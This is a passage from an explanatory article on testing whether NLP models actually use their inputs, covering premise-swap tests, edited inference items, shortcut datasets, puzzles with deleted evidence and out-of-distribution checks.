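|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

The average is 73%. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone could not have followed these edits, because the hypothesis never changed. The word-counting model, which saw both sentences, scored only 16% on the same items, so the edits hadn't introduced an obvious new cue.

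Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was 42% for items that changed from neutral to entailment. They also edited 300 items from a related task, in which a third sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. If a man is sitting in a restaurant, "He is browsing a menu" makes it less likely that he is eating. The full model got 75% to 76% of these edited items right. Because there are only two labels, every error means that the model chose the label that was correct before the edit. So the model usually used the context, but apparently did not in about a quarter of these cases.

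The experiment has limited bearing on retention curves because its edits replaced whole phrases, and some edits probably changed words that would be on a short list of important ones. A test of a particular retained vocabulary has to leave the words in that vocabulary unchanged.

### Swapping the premise

Elazar and colleagues automated the idea so that they could test more models and tasks. They kept the hypothesis and replaced the premise with one from a random other example. The new premise almost always has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so the correct label is neutral. They considered only items that the model had labeled entailment or contradiction, and counted how often the swap changed its answer. A check of 50 pairs per dataset confirmed that the answer should change in 92% to 100% of cases. (They dropped SNLI, where many captions describe similar people and only 70% of the swapped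 pairs were really neutral.)

The table shows the range for fine-tuned models. RTE and MNLI are the inference datasets from the previous sections. In PAWS, a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the paragraph doesn't answer.

| Dataset | Part replaced | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | One sentence | 97–100% |
| MNLI | Premise | 47–82% |
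| PAWS | One sentence | 79–100% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question or paragraph | 98–99.5% |
| VQA 2.0 | Image | 64–65% |
| VQA 2.0 | Question | 89–90% |

On MNLI, the models kept their answer for 18% to 53% of the items even though the premise had been swapped for an unrelated one. This is a serious failure, and a more natural one than failing on a fragment, because every sentence is complete. On the other text datasets, most models rarely kept their answer after the swap.

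The VQA results are also relevant to the first retention curve, which Mudrakarta and colleagues took as a sign that their network relied mostly on the image. The two later models in this test changed their answers more often when the question changed than when the image did. (Elazar and colleagues describe this as greater attention to images, but their figures point the other way.)

Partial-input baselines did not reliably predict these results. When the baseline was less than ten points better than always giving the most common label, the full models almost always responded to the swap. When the baseline was strong, results varied. MNLI and the reading-comprehension datasets both had strong baselines, but models often failed to respond to the swap on MNLI and rarely failed to on reading comprehension.

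Higher accuracy didn't guarantee more reliance on the premise either. GPT-3's accuracy on MNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4% when the prompt included nine worked examples, but the share of answers that changed after a swap fell from 93% to 62%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized MNLI, but that doesn't explain why the problem would appear when the prompt includes examples.

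A high score on this test is weaker evidence than a low one, because a model can pass just by detecting that two sentences are unrelated, which it can do by counting the words they share. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to the training data of T5-large, another language model, the share of answers that changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned to use the premise, or only to detect mismatched pairs.

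### Recent models and missing evidence

Recent models also give mixed results. When Shaib and colleagues replaced words with antonyms, the OLMo 2 models they tested still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time, which is shallow processing by the definition above. By contrast, Balepur and colleagues found that their models did much better on ARC and on MMLU, a college-level test, with the questions than without them. On a set of graduate-level questions, three models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, but there was a clear gap when they reasoned first. The similar scores don't prove that the models ignored the questions, since they may have got different items right in each condition.

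In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) removed necessary evidence from 53 United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations and asks the solver to translate new ones. The examples are supposed to contain everything the solver needs. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it.

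Majmudar and Filatova counted, for each example, the questions that need a word found only in that example. They then deleted the example with the highest count. In 46 of the puzzles, this left at least one question without a word it needed. They told the models to use only the given examples and to answer "N/A" when the information was insufficient. The next table shows the average share of exactly correct answers, with declined puzzles counted as zero.

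| Model | Intact | Random example deleted | Chosen example deleted | Puzzles newly declined after the chosen deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 24.1% | 29.3% | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% | 2 |

The models rarely declined a puzzle because of the deletion. Even Claude's eleven cases are weak evidence that it read carefully, because it also newly declined ten puzzles when a random example was deleted. After the chosen deletion, it also attempted nine puzzles that it had declined when they were complete.

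The small drops in accuracy don't show that the models answered without the evidence. If a deletion affects one of a puzzle's twenty questions, the score can fall by at most five percentage points, and it won't fall at all if the model had already got that question wrong. The same caution applies to the 21 of 53 puzzles where Gemini did at least as well on a version it had itself judged unsolvable. Its score stayed the same on fourteen of these and rose on the other seven, in one case from 70% to 90%, but each model attempted each version only once, so chance could account for some of these gains.

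There are also legitimate ways to recover a missing word. The count treats every distinct string of letters as a separate word, so it misses a stem that occurs elsewhere with a different ending. A model might also know some of the language or remember the published puzzle. Majmudar and Filatova don't try to separate these explanations.

Changing the evidence would be more informative than deleting it. A tester could replace *hoti* with an invented word in the example and the answer key. A model that works from the examples would then use the invented word, while one that relies on memory would still write *hoti*.

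### Shortcuts that deletion misses

A model whose curve rises slowly doesn't necessarily understand its input. The online shop's classifier follows a trivial rule, looking up 500 product names, but its curve rises very slowly. Other simple rules depend on a relation between words, so no short list of words is enough to apply them.

One such rule is to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) includes test items designed to catch models that use this rule. "The doctor believed the lawyer danced" contains every word of "The lawyer danced" but doesn't entail it, because the doctor may be wrong. A model that follows the rule must compare nearly all the words in both sentences, so its retention curve would probably rise slowly. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, such a model could also score almost perfectly on their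 swapping test, because unrelated sentences share few words.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an artificial dataset to show how a shortcut can escape a partial-input baseline. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination gave away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
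|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word alone is compatible with all three labels, so a model that uses the code word from only one sentence can do no better than chance, but a model that sees both sentences can label every pair correctly without understanding either one.

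A word-dropping test could catch this particular shortcut, since keeping the six code words would be enough for full accuracy. It would miss a version in which thousands of different word pairs gave away the labels. Feng and colleagues found signs of something similar in SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 88.28% with both sentences. When they trained one on the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%. The extra noun thus removed 15% of the errors:

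$$\frac{74.6 - 70.1}{100 - 70.1} \approx 0.15$$

It also closed about a quarter of the gap to the full model. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun is "camera". The correct label is contradiction, which the model predicted only with the noun. In the most similar training examples, children were smiling at cameras.

Feng and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the noun useless to a person and therefore an artifact of the dataset. People tend to smile for photographs, so someone forced to guess might well pick contradiction. Another of their examples adds the noun "train" to "A boy is playing with toys", where "toy train" is an easy guess. They did not ask people to label these fragments, so it's unclear how much of the 4.5-point gain comes from ordinary knowledge.

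In either case, the useful noun differs from item to item. A shared list would need "camera", "train" and many others to capture most of the effect, so the effect would hardly show in the early part of a retention curve.

### Whether a new dataset reveals shortcuts

Developers often check for shortcuts by testing a model on a dataset from another source. If the shortcuts work only in the original dataset, accuracy should fall. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined this assumption for models that answer questions by selecting part of a passage. All of the models were trained on SQuAD, and five were among the most downloaded of their kind.

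The researchers measured how much models rely on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and measured how much lower a model's accuracy was on the second group. They then ranked the models by this difference and by accuracy on each of five other datasets.

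The middle column below gives Kendall's tau, a measure of how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The last column shows how far accuracy fell when the shortcuts didn't work, for a RoBERTa model trained on that row's dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking | Drop for a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
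| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

A tau of 0.81 means that the rankings agree on about 90% of all pairs of models, while 0.09 means they agree on about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. (A second table in the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA.) Testing on NaturalQuestions or SearchQA therefore revealed less about these shortcuts than testing on more SQuAD questions.

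This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD did. This overlap also makes it more likely that shared quirks helped Longpre and colleagues' reduced questions transfer between models trained on different datasets.

The study covers only five shortcuts and one type of question answering, so the rankings may not carry over to current language models. But neither good accuracy on a new dataset nor a slow retention curve can rule out shortcuts that the tester hasn't looked for.

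### Choosing which words to change next

The best case for the word-dropping test is as a cheap screen before the more expensive work of editing inputs. A curve with ten vocabulary sizes on 10,000 questions takes 100,000 runs of the model and no human labor. Srikanth and Rudinger needed one person to write 600 edits and another to check them. The word-dropping test can help decide where to spend that effort:

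1. Choose a vocabulary size at which the model keeps much of its above-floor accuracy.
2. Find the questions that the model answers correctly and in the same way with and without the unlisted words.
3. In each one, replace an unlisted word so that the correct answer changes, and have a second person check the new answer.
4. Count how often the model keeps its old answer.

Mudrakarta and colleagues assume that most people are experts at answering questions. People can't check by hand whether a large dataset is representative, but they can see which words in a question ought to matter. An important word that has little influence on the model is a good candidate for an edit. The researchers found the "spherical" bricks edit this way, as well as the replacement subjects that left 75.6% of the image network's correct answers unchanged.

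The same approach worked with their reading-comprehension network. One question asked whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV, and "Super" had low attribution. A distractor sentence about someone who took another person's place after "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the network. In another question, about where Victoria ranks in Australia, "Australia" had high attribution. A distractor about New Zealand did not mislead the network, but one that kept "Australia" did.

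False alarms from the screen are a minor problem because editing the question reveals them. Suppose the network answers "yellow" from the word "color" alone because the picture shows a lemon and nothing else on a table. When the question is edited to ask about the table, the network should give the table's color. Missed shortcuts are a bigger problem because the tester never edits the questions that would reveal them. It therefore helps to reserve some edits for randomly chosen questions and for pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. The random questions also provide a way to check the screen. If the model fails on them as often as on the questions selected by the screen, the word list did not help find the model's weaknesses.
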